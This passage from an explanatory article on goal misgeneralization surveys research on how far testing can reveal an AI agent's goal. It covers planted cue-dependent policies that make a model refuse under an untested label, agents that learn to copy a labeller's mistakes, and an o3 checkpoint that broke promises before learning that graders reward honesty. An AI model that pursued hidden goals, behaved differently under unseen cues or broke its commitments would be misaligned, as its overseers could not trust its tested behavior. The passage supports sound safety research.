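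In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The system has learned exactly how patients respond to each. It then meets patients who take another drug that always gives them good blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything seen in training, but they disagree about these patients. Working through the two models gives these shares of patients with a good outcome:

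| Model of the disease | Training, A | Training, B | With the other drug, A | With the other drug, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second will choose A, even though both have the same goal and behaved identically in training.

Bellot and his co-authors also show when behaviour in training does rule out a choice. In this example, an observer can be sure that the system won't choose A only if

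$$P_B(\text{good pressure, good outcome})+P_A(\text{good pressure, bad outcome})>1$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of training patients under each treatment. Only 40 per cent of the training patients had good blood pressure, so neither term can exceed 0.4 and the sum can't reach 1, whatever the outcomes were. The new situation would have to cover more than half of training before the observer could exclude anything. As its share falls towards zero, the limits on what the agent might do disappear.

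Watching the agent in more environments tightens the limits, which is a formal reason to run several different tests. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the environment has changed, and not how, can't rule out any decision.

They then drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. Suppose the medical system pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If the two are closely related in training, the observer can still slightly narrow down the system's estimate of how much better B is than A. For instance, if a good measured outcome counts as good by the system's own standard at least 90 per cent of the time, the estimate must lie between −0.64 and 0.82, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two are related, the estimate could be anywhere on the scale.

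These limits are for the worst case, where any model that fits the data is possible. But training tends to produce some kinds of agent much more often than others. Brown and Young, for example, correctly predicted about 90 per cent of their maze agents' preferences in new pairings. So an observer may well be able to make good predictions even where nothing can be proved, but those predictions rely on experience with similar agents or tests as well as on the agent's record in training.

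The ambiguity lemma from Friedl and colleagues also establishes only a possibility, that training which fits two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. It applies only if, in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, so it isn't a prediction that a particular agent will go wrong.

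The lemma still applies after developers retrain an agent that failed a test. Suppose their agent ignores moved coins, so they add the test levels to its training and continue until it passes. This rules out goals that would produce different behavior from coin-seeking in those levels, but the agent could still have any goal that produces the same behavior as coin-seeking in both the old and new levels. One solution that the lemma leaves open is a training method that selects among perfectly performing agents, perhaps by using evidence from inside the network.

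Friedl and colleagues have a stronger result for faulty feedback. Suppose the engineer who labels code in their example regularly overlooks one kind of fault, and the agent can learn to predict when this will happen. Then every agent that performs perfectly by the training reward must copy the engineer's judgement, including the mistakes, so training favours the wrong goal rather than leaving the question open.

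### A cue that nobody varied

A tester can vary the coin, the walls and the layout without changing the cue that controls the agent's behavior. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built language models whose behavior depends on a cue that such tests can miss.

The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice questions that each began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They wrote answers for two characters, each of whom starts by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After training on equal numbers of both characters' answers, the model replied as each character about half the time.

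The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, and rewarded correct answers. The model soon replied as Alice almost every time:

| Label on the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 63% |
| B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

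To see why, treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, $\pi_w=\sum_i w_i\pi_i$, where training changes only the weights. If policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ in training and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, each training step changes the score that sets the policy's weight in proportion to

$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Policies that get more reward than average gain weight, and the others lose it. This expression doesn't include what a policy does under label B, so training on label A can't select against a policy that refuses under label B. Barzdukas and his co-authors also prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight gains weight relative to the other. A small initial preference can therefore grow into a consistent one, even though the reward never favoured it.

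A tester who used only label A could try thousands of new questions and would find that the model tries to answer all of them. Even if the tester distinguished between rival goals under label A and got a correct result for that label, the result would be wrong for label B.

The effect also appeared in larger versions of the experiment. One used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three of the labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60 per cent on those labels and fell to zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and the researchers trained the model on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026. Each round corrected the model's behaviour for the year it covered, but the model still refused every question marked 2027. This is not very surprising, because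 none of the policies in the mixture answered questions marked 2027, so training had no better policy to select.

The two-character result held for several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two real sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. But Barzdukas and colleagues planted the policies themselves and describe the work as an existence proof. It shows that training can improve behaviour under one cue and ruin it under another, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. The practical lesson for testers is to vary anything the agent could use to tell which kind of situation it is in, including details irrelevant to the task, such as dates, labels and formatting.

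### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

Two researchers can agree on everything an agent did in a test and still disagree about whether running to the end is its goal, because they mean different things by "goal".

One answer follows Dennett's intentional stance: an agent has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a goal $U$, they consider every level of success an agent could have at it. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. They then pick whichever of these policies $\pi'$ best predicts the agent's actual choices, and compare it with guessing at random:

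$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $s_D$ is what the agent knows when it makes that decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

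The same calculation shows what a decoupling test adds. The table compares the goal of getting cheese with the goal of reaching the right-hand end:

| Where the cheese is | What the mouse does | Score for cheese | Score for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side, equally often | Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| On either side, equally often | Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

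Both descriptions perfectly predict what the mouse does in training. The test shows which one still does so when the cheese moves, and on this view there is no further fact about the mouse's real goal. The tester should put the cheese on both sides. If it were always on the left in the test, a mouse that always went right would get the full score of 0.69 for cheese, because reliably avoiding something scores as high as reliably reaching it.

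The goal that best predicts an agent's behavior may not be the reward that shaped it. MacDermott and his co-authors computed optimal policies for a grid in which they gradually enlarged the rewarded area. The policies went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal, with high rewards only on those squares, fitted them better than the true reward did. Similarly, "seeks coins near its route" might fit an agent better than "seeks coins" if it never had a reason to go farther in the levels. The researchers acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations in which they observe the agent, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

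*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The definition therefore depends on how the system responds to interventions, and a good fit to a goal isn't enough. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

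In their own example, a mouse walks on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse ended up on the wrong side three times out of four, these two probabilities would swap. A mouse that knew this and wanted cheese would start choosing left.

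Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can adapt to before it settles on a policy from changes that come afterwards. Moving the coin after a CoinRun policy has been trained, a typical decoupling test, is a change of the second kind, because the network no longer learns. By their definition, such a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, though the training process that produced it is. On this view, the test is evidence of what training built into the policy, not of what the policy would adapt to achieve.

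The experiment in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of training levels is closer to what Kenton and colleagues' definition describes. Training adapted to the change and produced policies that went for the coin much more often. So one could say that the training process was directed at the coin, although many of the policies it produced were not. Some trained systems can also adapt without retraining on the task itself. The late o3 checkpoint nearly stopped breaking its promises once it had learned from documents that graders reward honesty, which is the kind of change that counts under this definition. The agent that kept following a misleading partner through repeated penalties did not adapt, although it might have.

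Other researchers think of a goal as a structure inside the system that causes its behaviour, and a decoupling test gives only indirect evidence of such a structure. If an agent that can see and reach a moved coin ignores it, the network probably contains nothing that both represents coins in general and directs the agent towards them. If the agent fetches the coin, many internal arrangements could be responsible. Researchers can also use the test to choose levels in which to edit a suspected goal, since the edit should make the most difference where rival goals would lead to different moves. But activations that steer an agent may not represent a goal, as the belief-or-desire objection to the maze experiments showed.

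*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises two further problems for this view. Different networks may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so there may be no common pattern to find. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be finding cheese, although nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

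In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This counts against the idea that a goal leaves the same mark on the weights of every network. It is much weaker evidence about whether one particular network contains a structure that guides its behaviour. The maze and Sokoban studies looked for such structures by changing activations while a network was running, and those changes redirected the agent.

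Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, mainly because any goal can be made more specific. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want it now or be just as happy with it later, and may or may not be satisfied with half. In general, if an agent's behaviour fits a goal described by $n$ conditions, it may fit a goal with one more condition equally well. A score for goal-directedness would then describe how well a system fits the observer's model of it, and not a property of the system alone. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watching how their behaviour develops, instead of trying to name the goal.

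If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a decoupling test is evidence only about the distinction it was built to draw. The choice between a yellow gem and a red line showed something about colour and shape, but left open whether the agent was pursuing yellow or anything bright in the green channel. Someone who defends attributing goals to agents can reply that further tests could settle each such question, as a test with a green line partly settled this one. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there will always be more questions. Amin and Singh's proof shows that settling them all would require fixing in advance a complete list of what the agent could be pursuing. This is easy for the squares of a small grid, but nobody yet knows how to write the list for a network whose only input is pixels or text.
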